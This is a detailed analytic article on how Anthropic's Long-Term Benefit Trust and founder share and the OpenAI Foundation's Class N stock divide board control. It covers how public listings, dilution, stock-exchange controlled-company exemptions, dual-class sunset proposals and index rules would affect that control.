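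This condition affects one of the seven seats, but that seat gives the Trust its majority. The trustees fill three seats freely and the founders fill three. If the founders' allies on the committee reject the trustees' candidate for the designated seat and the staff agree with them, the Trust is left with three directors of its own choosing. In this sense, Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. But nothing in the reported rule lets them name their own director to that seat, and they have no say over the Trust's other three seats. If the condition covered more than one seat, the Trust would be much weaker.

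The founders cannot call the vote themselves. The nominating committee decides whether to hold it, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee but may not control it. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so a Trust with four dependable directors could make sure the committee was on its side before any dispute began. With three of six directors, it would need support from at least one of the others.

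TechCrunch compared this arrangement with the staff revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic appears to have made that kind of power a formal right, and its staff would find it easier to vote against the Trust than to quit.

The ballot could also help the trustees. If employees backed the Trust's candidate, the committee would have lost in public, and the founders would find it hard to keep resisting a director their own staff had approved. The way Anthropic divides votes among employees would therefore matter a good deal. If each person has one vote, recent hires would dominate because the company has grown so quickly. If votes rise with seniority or equity, long-serving staff, who have the most money at stake, would have more influence. The S-1's cover doesn't specify how votes would be divided.

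### Changing or ending the Trust

Before the listing, no clause in Anthropic's charter let other shareholders override the Trust. The Trust's Class T stock could be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Yet Morley and colleagues had written that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust. To resolve the conflict, loops inferred that the power to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which governed the Trust and was not yet public.

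Outsiders had worried about this question for some time. In 2024 the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported on the charter and its past versions, obtained from the State of Delaware. It considered the votes needed to change the Trust's powers the only moderately important new information in them.

Delaware law also protects the trustees by giving each class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its powers, a right the company cannot remove in its charter. Because the Trust is the only holder of Class T, the trustees can veto an amendment that would take away their seats, even if the founders and every public shareholder supported it. The Trust would also keep its majority if the board were enlarged, provided the charter follows the S-1's cover, which gives Class T a majority of the authorised seats.

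A merger could avoid the separate vote. Delaware's courts have held that this vote is not automatically required when a company alters its stock through a merger, including one with its own subsidiary. Lawyers who know this write charters that extend the protection to mergers. If Anthropic's charter does not, the founders could pass such a merger in the general vote, but the board would have to approve it first. With all seven seats filled, the founders would need the support of at least one director elected by the Trust, and the trustees could try to replace a director who seemed likely to agree.

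The trust agreement gives shareholders a more direct route, which is to vote to end the Trust. 凤凰网 reported that, after the founders' control ends, the Trust continues until 85% of common shareholders vote to end it or until it withdraws with the board's approval. Holders of just over 15% of the votes can defeat the proposal, so the threshold's effect depends on which votes count. The estimates below use today's holdings, which Zinner puts at 14.6% of all stock for Amazon and 13.4% for Google.

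| What counts toward the 85% | Who could block a vote to end the Trust |
| --- | --- |
| Class A shares only | The founders, with about 14%, and a small part of the staff |
| All general votes, while the founder share exists | The founders alone, since everyone else has at most 49.9% |
| All shares with economic rights, voting or not | Any two of Amazon, Google and the founders, who own about 9% between them |

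Amazon and Google could not end the Trust on their own under any of these counts, contrary to the concern raised in the earlier forum post that called the Trust powerless. If only voting shares count, the two companies have no say, and selling their shares would give the votes to the buyers.

The figures also weaken Jesse Fried's prediction that trustees would back off for fear that investors might end the Trust. At present, outside investors could end it only if the founders or much of the staff joined them. Trustees might still give way to investors for other reasons, such as a collapsing share price, but the Trust is unlikely to be abolished. Trustees have most reason to fear the founders on this point, but even the founders would need 70% of Class A to reach 85% of the general vote.

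### When founders and trustees agree

Outside shareholders cannot block what is agreed by the founders and trustees, who together choose the whole board. The founder share alone is enough to pass anything the board puts to shareholders. Class A holders do keep a separate vote on amendments that would harm their class, and the law gives nonvoting holders the same protection. Popular AI (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the structure may shield long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objected that a small group's judgement on safety and access could shape Claude for years.

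Anthropic's share terms make it very hard for outsiders to change the mission, but the founders and trustees could agree to weaken it fairly easily. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the votes for a PBC to drop its public benefit, but an ordinary majority is now enough. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher bar, a willing board could use the founder share's votes to change the company's purpose or end its status as a PBC. The Trust could also step down with the board's approval. Neither step would need votes from public shareholders.

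### When they disagree

Suppose the trustees want to hold back a new model for several months and the founders refuse. The trustees usually cannot order a delay themselves, so they have to work through the board, which can instruct or dismiss the chief executive. When every seat is filled, this takes four votes, so all four of the Trust's directors must agree. If one of them sides with the founders, the founders win by four votes to three.

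The trustees could then remove the director who hesitated. They can do this on their own authority in three of their four seats. In the fourth, the designated seat, the nominating committee could object and the staff would vote, probably during a public dispute over whether to release a product that might affect the value of the staff's shares.

Even with 50.1% of the vote, the founders have limited legal power over the Trust. Under Delaware law, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so the founders cannot dismiss the Trust's choices for disagreeing with them. They cannot replace the trustees either, because sitting trustees choose new ones. They could use the general vote to change the company's bylaws, which Delaware law lets shareholders do without the board's consent. Bylaws govern matters such as how directors call meetings, so changing them could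 slow the Trust down, but a bylaw that contradicts the charter has no force. Anthropic's charter may also require more than a simple majority to change the bylaws.

The founders would benefit more from acting quickly than from these procedures, because they run the company and their staff can release a model in a day. The trustees would have to learn of the plan, persuade or replace directors, and perhaps wait for an employee vote. They could move quickly only if directors who took the safety concern seriously already held all four seats, and one of those seats was empty in late October.

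The trustees therefore have enough legal power to win a dispute, but only if they prepare well in advance and keep either the staff or the nominating committee on their side. They have more power than advisers would, but much less than the right to elect a majority of the board implies. The founders' position is more reliable, because they can usually get what they want by preventing four directors from acting together.

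### After the founder share lapses

Once the founder share is gone, 1% of the Class A shares would carry 1% of the general vote, and large investors could win the three seats that the founders now fill. Under the staggered terms, the seven directors would be split into groups of two, two and three, with one group up for election each year. Depending on how Anthropic distributed the seats, shareholders might need three annual meetings to replace all three of their directors, and they would still be one seat short of a majority.

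Only the trustees would be able to choose most of the board, but staggered terms might slow them too. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. Under Anthropic's S-1, the Trust can also remove the directors it elects. If the default rule applied to those directors after the change, the trustees would have to wait up to three years to replace one without cause. If the charter exempts them, the trustees could act at once, and the staggered terms would restrain only the other shareholders.

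The Trust would also be easier to abolish than it is today. The founders' pledged donations would cut their stake in Class A from about 14% to about 3%, and staff will sell shares over the years. The people most likely to defend the Trust would then hold too little to defeat an 85% vote by themselves. But charities that still owned the founders' donated shares might oppose abolition. If the 85% applies to all outstanding shares, not voting would also count against ending the Trust, and many small investors never vote.

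KSL reported that if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the new holder could choose a majority of the directors who would interpret them.

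## What a listing would leave of the OpenAI Foundation's control

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects four of seven, and OpenAI has no founder share that competes with the Foundation's power. Selling stock to the public would shrink the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares but not affect its right to appoint the board. New investors could not take that right away, but the Foundation's directors could give it up, and nine of those eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

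### Appointing and removing directors

Delaware accepted OpenAI Group's charter on 28 October 2025. It authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion of preferred stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one share above 17.87 billion is probably OpenAI's Class N share, since Aguilar and Bracy mention only one.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, each set conditions for allowing the reorganisation. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as sole. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review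 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the Foundation's alone, which overstates its control.

The charter also lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two nonprofits who had campaigned against the reorganisation. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation has thus given up the default protection against dismissal without cause, which the directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust still have.

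The clause would let investors remove directors, but the Foundation alone would fill the empty seats. The Group has nine directors, so investors could remove three in a year. Removing five, a majority, would take votes more than a year apart, and by the second vote the Foundation would have had time to appoint three replacements who shared its views. Not For Private Gain still argued that the clause weakened the nonprofit, because investors could single out directors who seemed too attached to the mission. The threat alone might make such a director more cautious. The Foundation can remove directors more easily, since its board can replace any of them at any time by its own vote, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

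### Who can change the special stock

While the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval for six kinds of action. The Group needs approval to change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N stock, or sell the company or its material assets. It also needs approval to create or issue stock that votes on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock, and to make any change to the charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the holder of Class N, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

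That last phrase closes the merger loophole that may exist at Anthropic, because the Foundation could refuse. A change to Class N would need approval from the Group's board, a majority of the shareholders' votes under Delaware's ordinary rule, and the Foundation, which could block the change even if every public shareholder voted for it.

The memorandum sets no date on which the Foundation's rights end. It lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up Class N. Investors have no vote on this, and no state official has to approve it.

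The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, or a charter amendment that would end or materially reduce its Class N rights. The notice counts only once it contains all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review it. That gives the state enough time to prepare a lawsuit, in which it could argue that directors who gave up control for nothing had breached their duty to the charity.

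Notice is weaker than a veto, though, and much would depend on how willing the attorney general was to fight. Both states elected attorneys general in November 2026, so the officials who receive a notice in 2027 may not be the ones who negotiated these terms. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so California would have to consent if OpenAI wanted to be released from it before listing, as Jesse Fried suggested it might.

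### What a share issue dilutes

If OpenAI Group had 1,000 shares and the Foundation owned 260 of them (26%), selling 100 new shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's stake to 260 of 1,100, or about 23.6%. The Foundation would still appoint all nine directors, because Class N shares carry that right however many other shares exist.

The Foundation's ordinary shareholding has probably shrunk already. It was 26%, worth about $130 billion, when the reorganisation closed, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. The actual stake would be higher if some of the money bought existing holders' shares,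 and somewhat lower if OpenAI also issued stock to staff or in acquisitions.

The current private round would reduce the Foundation's stake slightly further, to about 21.9% if the round reached the target EconoTimes reported. An offering that then increased the share count by 10% would leave the Foundation with just under 20%.

A smaller holding reduces the Foundation's ordinary voting power on charter changes and other proposals outside the six protected items, and makes it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. On mergers and on Class N itself, the Foundation's right of approval already counts for more than its shares. The table assumes that each share has one vote and that removing a director takes two-thirds of all outstanding votes.

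| Point in time | Foundation's ordinary stake | Share of everyone else's votes needed to remove a director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorganisation, October 2025 | 26% | 90% |
| After the March 2026 round, if all new stock | 22.3% | 86% |
| After a further $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | 85% |
| After a listing that adds 10% more shares | 19.9% | 83% |
| If the Foundation then sold half its shares | 10% | 74% |
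| If it sold all of them | 0% | 67% |

Even after a listing, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would need Microsoft's support. On the same assumptions, Microsoft would still hold about 21% if it neither bought nor sold shares. Together the two would hold about 40%, more than enough to block the two-thirds vote needed for removal. But Microsoft is a large commercial partner of OpenAI, so the Foundation could not count on its help in a dispute about delaying a product. If the Foundation sold most of its shares, the other shareholders could eventually reach two-thirds without Microsoft.

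The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to buy shares in the company at a set price. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the number of shares grows with the price above that point. It has not published the number. The Group was worth about $500 billion at the reorganisation, so on the dilution assumed above, a valuation of $1.25 trillion would put the share price at about 2.1 times its starting level. The price would have to rise almost fivefold again by 2040 for the warrant to pay out.

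The warrant therefore adds nothing to the Foundation's votes at a 2027 listing, but it already forms a large part of its reported wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the reorganisation, which listed $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, apparently the warrant, at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that a reward for a tenfold rise would tempt the Foundation to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. After a listing, the Foundation's directors could see from the share price each trading day how close they were to that reward.

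### The same people on both boards

In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. Zico Kolter was still the only Foundation director who was not on the Group's board. The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year, and OpenAI had planned for one of the existing directors to step back from the Group's board. Instead, it met the requirement in September by adding the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the eleventh member of the Foundation's board, so none of the nine shared directors had to leave the Group's board.

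If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, those nine can outvote Kolter and Christiano on anything, including whether to keep Class N. They also decide on their own reappointment to the Group. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. This argument has some merit, since directors who attend both boards know far more about the company than outside trustees could. But the appointment right is supposed to let the Foundation replace a Group board that has strayed from the mission, and the directors who would make that decision are mostly the ones who would be replaced.

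Many of the directors have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to the company or its market, out of the ten who served before Christiano arrived. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer, and Nubank and BNY are customers too. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy. None of this proves that anyone has neglected the mission, and experienced executives nearly always have such ties.

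California's remedy is annual training from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers for directors who serve on both boards. This protection seems weak because an officer of the company helps teach the directors how to supervise it.

Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the Group, Class N would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to repel an unsolicited takeover bid. The concern resembles the objection that a council of pension funds made to SpaceX's share terms. After a listing, Class N could keep out investors who care only about profit, but it could also protect managers who had come to think the same way.

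There is better evidence that the Foundation acts independently on safety. Its safety committee can order the Group to hold back a model, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, though OpenAI has not said what the delays concerned or how long they lasted. The committee's authority over the Group rests on a separate contract that OpenAI has not published, so investors cannot yet tell whether that authority would continue unchanged after an offering. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the contract and the Class N powers would survive an offering.

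It is also doubtful whether the Foundation has the capacity to supervise a listed company. In September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any Foundation staff worked on overseeing the Group. Taylor, testifying in the same case as Kolter, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group was the part that "ensures safety". A board that sees its job mainly as making grants is unlikely to replace the company's directors over a disagreement about risk.

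### Selling stock to pay for grants

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported a far larger budget for 2026, and the Foundation has pledged $25 billion over an unspecified period to health research and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

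Shares in a private company are hard to sell because the seller has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. After a listing, once the usual ban on early sales had expired, the Foundation could sell on any trading day. Its current plans would not require it to sell much, since the whole $25 billion pledge equals 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The people who most want the Foundation to keep control of OpenAI are also asking it to spend faster, which could lead it to sell shares that help protect its directors from removal. Not For Private Gain complained that giving a billion dollars a year amounts to less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, while the law makes private foundations, the kind a wealthy family typically endows, spend about 5%. If the Foundation met that standard entirely by selling stock, a 20% holding would fall to about 12% in ten years.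 Charity law also generally expects directors to diversify an endowment unless they have a good reason not to.

Tax law poses a more serious threat, though a remote one for now. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which faces looser rules, and examines what would follow if it lost that status. Federal law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Treasury rules normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and Class N carries all of that power. On that reading, reclassification as a private foundation could force the Foundation to give up its right to appoint directors, even if it owned very few ordinary shares.

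The Foundation's stake might also shrink without it selling any shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a proposal that surfaced in July. OpenAI has not said whether the shares would be new or come from existing holders. New shares would dilute everyone and leave the Foundation with about 21% before a listing. If the whole 5% came from the Foundation, it would have about 17%, and the other investors would give up nothing.

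### Rewriting the charter before an offering

To go public, OpenAI would have to change its stock structure and charter. Private companies with several series of preferred stock normally convert them into common stock and adopt a new charter when they list. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's charter had not changed between the reorganisation and September 2026, so a listing would probably reopen the terms of Class N for the first time. Anthropic created its founder share at the same stage.

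The Foundation would have a strong position in this negotiation, because the Group would need its written approval to sell the public shares that carry any vote on electing directors. The Group may authorise more Class B stock, or issue it to pay for an acquisition, without that approval, but neither exception covers selling it to the public for cash. The Foundation could ask for something in return, such as an end to the shareholders' removal right.

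Underwriters and large investors could also ask for concessions, such as a sunset on Class N or a few board seats elected by ordinary shareholders. The Foundation would have to agree, and California would receive 21 days' notice. The Foundation would have two reasons to consider such requests. Its stake would be worth more if the shares sold at a higher price, and nine of its eleven directors would also be responsible for making the offering succeed. Even a modest concession, such as two elected seats out of eleven, could seem sensible to everyone involved and still end the Foundation's sole right to appoint the board.

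Investors may not challenge the Foundation's control. Anthropic's record offering sold with the Trust's board majority in place, so OpenAI's bankers can argue that investors will accept almost any governance terms. Weaker demand in OpenAI's current private round could give investors more room to bargain, although nobody has reported that Class N caused it.

### Set beside Anthropic

No report has surfaced that OpenAI's founders or executives will get special voting stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that founders typically want such stock because their economic stake alone would give them little say among public shareholders. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reported that Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI in April 2026, so he would have no votes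 of his own at a shareholder meeting. His job security depends on the Foundation's directors, who include Altman himself.

If OpenAI wanted an equivalent of Anthropic's founder share, the Foundation would have to approve any version with a vote on electing directors. A share with votes only on other matters might not need that approval. The Foundation would still control the board and could still refuse a sale of the company, so such a share would be worth much less to its holder than Anthropic's.

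Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to force Altman out of OpenAI's leadership, but a federal jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, and only a successful appeal could reopen the question.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission body | The Foundation, with eleven directors, nine of them also on the company's board | The Trust, with five seats and no trustee on the company's board |
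| Seats it chooses | All nine | Four of seven |
| Economic stake | About 22% by outside estimate, plus the warrant | None |
| Rival holder of votes | No single holder; other shareholders can remove up to a third of directors a year by a two-thirds vote | The founders' company, with 50.1% of the general vote |

Anthropic's trustees could lose a dispute because the founders and staff also have votes. OpenAI's executives do not need to outvote the Foundation as long as its directors agree with them. Kolter and Christiano are the most likely to object, and together they have two of the eleven votes.

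## Stock exchange rules for controlled companies

The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) argues in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic deliberately switched off shareholder oversight, leaving only governments to oversee it. Stock exchanges also set governance rules and can delist companies that break them. But Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) waive several of these rules when one holder controls the choice of directors. Anthropic already uses this exemption, and OpenAI would qualify for it.

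### The test and the exemptions

Nasdaq Rule 5615(c) defines a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. Shareholders count as a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting together. In a note to the rule, Nasdaq justifies the exemption for controlled companies on the grounds that majority owners have the right to pick directors and decide matters such as executives' pay.

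The NYSE has a similar rule in Section 303A of its manual. The version it filed in 2004 counted voting power in general, but the current version, like Nasdaq's, counts only votes for directors. The difference matters at Anthropic, where the founders lead the general vote but the Trust chooses most of the board.

| Subject | Ordinary listed company | Controlled company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Majority of independent directors | No requirement |
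| Executives' pay | Independent committee | No requirement |
| Director candidates | Independent committee (Nasdaq also accepts a vote of the independent directors) | No requirement |
| Audit committee | At least three members, all independent | Same |
| Meetings of independent directors without managers | Regular; Nasdaq expects at least two a year | Same |

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a controlled company on the NYSE must still meet the last two duties. The exchanges cannot waive the audit committee because Congress made it compulsory in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The committee's members choose the outside auditor and oversee the accounts, but they have no say over when an AI company releases a model.

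A company that stops being controlled has a year to comply fully with the independence rules. Each committee needs one independent member on the day the status ends, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. The board must also have an independent majority within a year. Nasdaq amended its rules in 2024 to count these periods from the date control ends, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Companies that have just gone public get a similar phase-in, although the NYSE otherwise applies its governance rules from the first day of trading.

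### Which holder makes Anthropic a controlled company

Anthropic says on the cover of its S-1 that it is "considered" a controlled company, but it does not name the controller there. KSL attributed the status to the Trust's power over the board, and the arithmetic supports this.

Nasdaq's definition has no formula for a board on which different classes of stock elect different directors. One reasonable method is to weight each holder's votes by the number of seats they help to fill. The Trust casts every vote for four of the seven seats, or 57% of the voting power for directors. The founder share carries 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats, or about 21% of the total. By this method, only the Trust passes. If Nasdaq looked only at the general ballot, the founders' company would pass too, by a tenth of a percentage point. An empty Trust seat makes no difference under either method,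 because the test concerns the power to elect directors rather than the number in office.

If the founder share lapsed, the Trust would still elect most of the board, and Anthropic would remain a controlled company. If the Trust ended first, the general vote would presumably fill all the seats, and the founders' company would then clearly qualify. Anthropic would lose the status only after both the founder share and the Trust had ended, and would keep it even then if Class T had passed to a new holder. An executive could therefore sit on the nominating committee decades after the last founder had left.

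### A founder on the nominating committee

Without controlled-company status, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, would have to leave the board's nominating committee within a year of the listing. Nasdaq lets a company without that status keep one non-independent member on the committee in exceptional circumstances, but that member cannot be a current executive.

Anthropic probably doesn't need the exemption for its full board. Its six-person board in October already had an independent majority if Yasmin Razavi counted as independent along with the Trust's three directors.

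The exemption does little for the Trust either. Even without it, a Nasdaq company may bypass its independent directors on a nomination when someone else has the legal right to nominate, such as an investor with a guaranteed seat. The Trust's seats seem to qualify. The founders could defeat any candidate an independent committee proposed for the three seats that all shareholders vote on.

The committee matters most for the Trust's designated director, because it can put the Trust's choice to an employee vote. The exemption allows a founder to help decide whether to call that vote, a decision an ordinary listed company would have to leave to directors who do not work for it. If Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's board majority, then the Trust's own power allows a founder to help challenge its choice.

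### OpenAI and the choice of exchange

OpenAI would pass the test easily on either exchange. The Foundation is a company and appoints all nine directors of OpenAI Group. Other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of them in a year, but this does not affect the result because the test counts only votes to elect directors. Selling ordinary shares would not affect the result either.

OpenAI could then seat Sam Altman on its nominating and pay committees. His nominating seat would matter less than Amodei's does at Anthropic, because the Foundation's board makes the appointments and Altman already sits on it. The pay committee seat would be more significant, since he would help set the pay of executives who report to him.

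The exemption would also spare OpenAI an awkward question about whether its outside directors are independent, since several of them run companies that buy its products. Nasdaq and the NYSE judge such ties differently. Under Nasdaq's rule, a director is not independent if the director's company has paid the listed company more than 5% of the listed company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is larger. Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, would have to provide more than 5% of OpenAI's revenue to exceed that limit. The NYSE sets the limit at 2% of the revenue of the director's own company or $1 million, whichever is larger. Sierra's chatbots run on OpenAI's models, so its payments could plausibly exceed the NYSE limit while falling far below Nasdaq's.

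With controlled status, this question would matter mainly for the audit committee and the meetings of independent directors. Federal rules do not disqualify an audit committee member just for sitting on the controlling shareholder's board. Foundation directors who met the other independence tests could therefore fill the whole committee, and serving on it would give them no reason to challenge the Foundation.

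### What a company can change after listing

Nasdaq and the NYSE let a company list with almost any division of votes. Once it has listed, Nasdaq Rule 5640 and NYSE Section 313 forbid it from disparately reducing the voting rights of existing holders of its publicly traded common stock. For example, it may not issue new supervoting stock, cap the votes of large holders or give extra votes to those who have held their shares longest. It may still sell new stock with fewer votes, but may not offer to swap that stock for existing shares.

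The rules grew out of a 1980s dispute over shares with unequal votes. The NYSE had refused for decades to list companies that had them, but it stopped enforcing that policy after General Motors issued a class of low-vote stock in 1984 and other exchanges offered looser terms. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule against taking votes from existing shareholders, but a federal appeals court struck it down two years later. In 1994 the exchanges agreed on a common policy of their own.

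Anthropic had to finalize the founder share before the public bought in. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders in September to approve the share. Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November, when purchases from the first day of trading settled. The founder share was due just before the closing, so the public owned no stock whose votes the founder share could reduce.

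After that date, the rules make it easier to weaken the founders' and the Trust's control of Anthropic than to strengthen it. Raising the founders' share of the vote from 50.1% to 60% would take votes from Class A holders, so Nasdaq would probably object. It would probably also object if the Trust gained the right to elect all seven directors, even though public shareholders cannot decide the outcome for the three seats the Trust does not elect. Allowing the founder share to continue with one remaining founder instead of three might also break the rule, since it would delay the day when Class A holders regain full voting power. Nasdaq would not object on these grounds to abolishing the Trust or cancelling the founder share, because neither would take votes from the public.

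This asymmetry matters if the Trust turns out to be too weak. Anthropic could still strengthen the trustees without affecting Class A stock, for example through a contract requiring their approval before certain releases. It could also remove the employee vote on the designated director, because employees' Class E stock does not trade publicly. Nasdaq's rule would not prevent either change, though Anthropic's own charter might.

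OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. The exchanges would not object if it ended shareholders' right to dismiss directors before a listing, but they might refuse afterwards, because public shareholders would be losing a right. An executive who wanted supervoting stock would also need to get it before the listing.

### The campaign for compulsory sunsets

Pension funds and other large investors have spent years asking the exchanges for stricter listing rules. In 2012 the Council of Institutional Investors urged both exchanges to reject new companies with unequal voting rights (Posner, *CII Advocates that New Companies with Dual-class Common be Ineligible for Listing*). The council counted 20 such companies among 170 that went public between January 2010 and March 2012.

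The Council of Institutional Investors asked for less in October 2018. *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, 2018) proposed, for future listings only, the seven-year limit that the council later urged on SpaceX. The council sent Nasdaq a similar petition. Each extension could last up to seven more years, according to the law firm Cooley (2018). Ken Bertsch, then the council's director, presented the proposal as a compromise in an interview for *Top U.S. funds seek sunset rules on dual-class share listings* (Kerber, 2018). The council's *Investors Petition NYSE, NASDAQ to Curb Listings of IPO Dual-Class Share Companies* (2018) relied mainly on accountability, as its letter to SpaceX later did. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel also argued that a founder's special skill tends to fade over time while the costs of unchecked control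 grow.

Neither exchange adopted the proposal. Nasdaq had already argued, in a 2017 policy paper on market reform, that companies should be free to choose their own share structure as long as they disclose it clearly, and that unequal votes let ordinary investors share in the success of innovative firms. Commercial interest probably also played a part, since exchanges earn fees from listings and a founder who dislikes one exchange's terms can go to the other. The NYSE's retreat in the 1980s suggests that exchanges are right to fear losing listings, and only a rule binding both would remove that fear.

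A year later, the council's general counsel, Jeffrey Mahoney, asked the SEC to seek authority to require sunsets because some people doubted it already had the power, according to IR Impact's *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019). The 1990 court ruling is one reason for that doubt. In 2022, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives would have imposed a seven-year limit on newly listed companies, but Anthropic listed in 2026 without such a limit.

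A rule of this kind would have affected the Trust as well as the founders. Class T is common stock with special votes on directors, so the council's proposal would probably cover it. The Trust's board majority would then expire in November 2033 unless a majority of Class A agreed to extend it. The Trust's supporters would have to win a vote to keep its majority, whereas now its opponents need 85% to end it. Once outside investors owned more than half of Class A, they would be able to decide the result.

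Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument fits the founders better than the trustees, who serve one-year terms and can bring in new members as the technology changes. The council's point about accountability applies to both, since nobody outside the Trust can vote out a trustee who performs badly. Some investors apply their own time limit when they vote on directors, but those votes have much less force than a listing rule would.

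### How much the exchanges restrain control

Stricter exchange rules would not necessarily have helped either company's mission. The exchanges require independent directors so that managers don't run a company for themselves at shareholders' expense. A director with no ties to Anthropic could still care only about its share price. The exchanges exempt controlled companies on the assumption that the controlling holder will supervise the managers.

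That assumption is fairly reasonable for the Trust, because its members do not work for Anthropic. The exemption is optional, and the Trust's directors could vote to remove Amodei from the nominating committee once they held all four of their seats. Until then, the founders gain more from the exemption than the trustees do. The assumption is much weaker at OpenAI, where the exchange would rely on the Foundation to supervise the Group's managers even though the Group's chief executive is one of the Foundation's directors.

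## Index providers and shares with unequal votes

Stock exchanges accept almost any division of votes at listing, but for a time some index providers did not. Funds that track an index don't buy shares in companies left out of it. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept companies with unequal votes out of its best-known indexes from 2017 to 2023. Of the five providers that matter most to Anthropic and OpenAI, only FTSE Russell still requires public shares to carry a minimum percentage of the votes. Anthropic's newly public shares probably fell short of that minimum on the first day, but an exception that FTSE Russell adopted in May 2026 would let the company in anyway.

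### The rules that followed Snap's offering

In March 2017 Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, went public by selling shares with no votes. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Council of Institutional Investors and others then lobbied the index providers to bar nonvoting stock, partly on behalf of index investors, who have to hold whatever the index contains.

FTSE Russell and S&P acted within days of each other that summer. From 31 July, S&P stopped adding companies with more than one class of share to the S&P 500 or to its indexes of medium-sized and small companies. Existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook kept their places, and S&P's broadest indexes stayed open to companies with several classes, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. S&P said such companies tended to treat their shareholders unequally. But its rule was based on the number of classes rather than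 on voting rights, so it also excluded companies whose second class existed for tax reasons and whose public investors had equal votes, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) pointed out.

S&P dropped its exclusion of companies with several share classes on 17 April 2023 after consulting investors. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) explained only that it reviews its criteria as "markets and investor sentiment evolve". These companies now qualify if they meet its other criteria.

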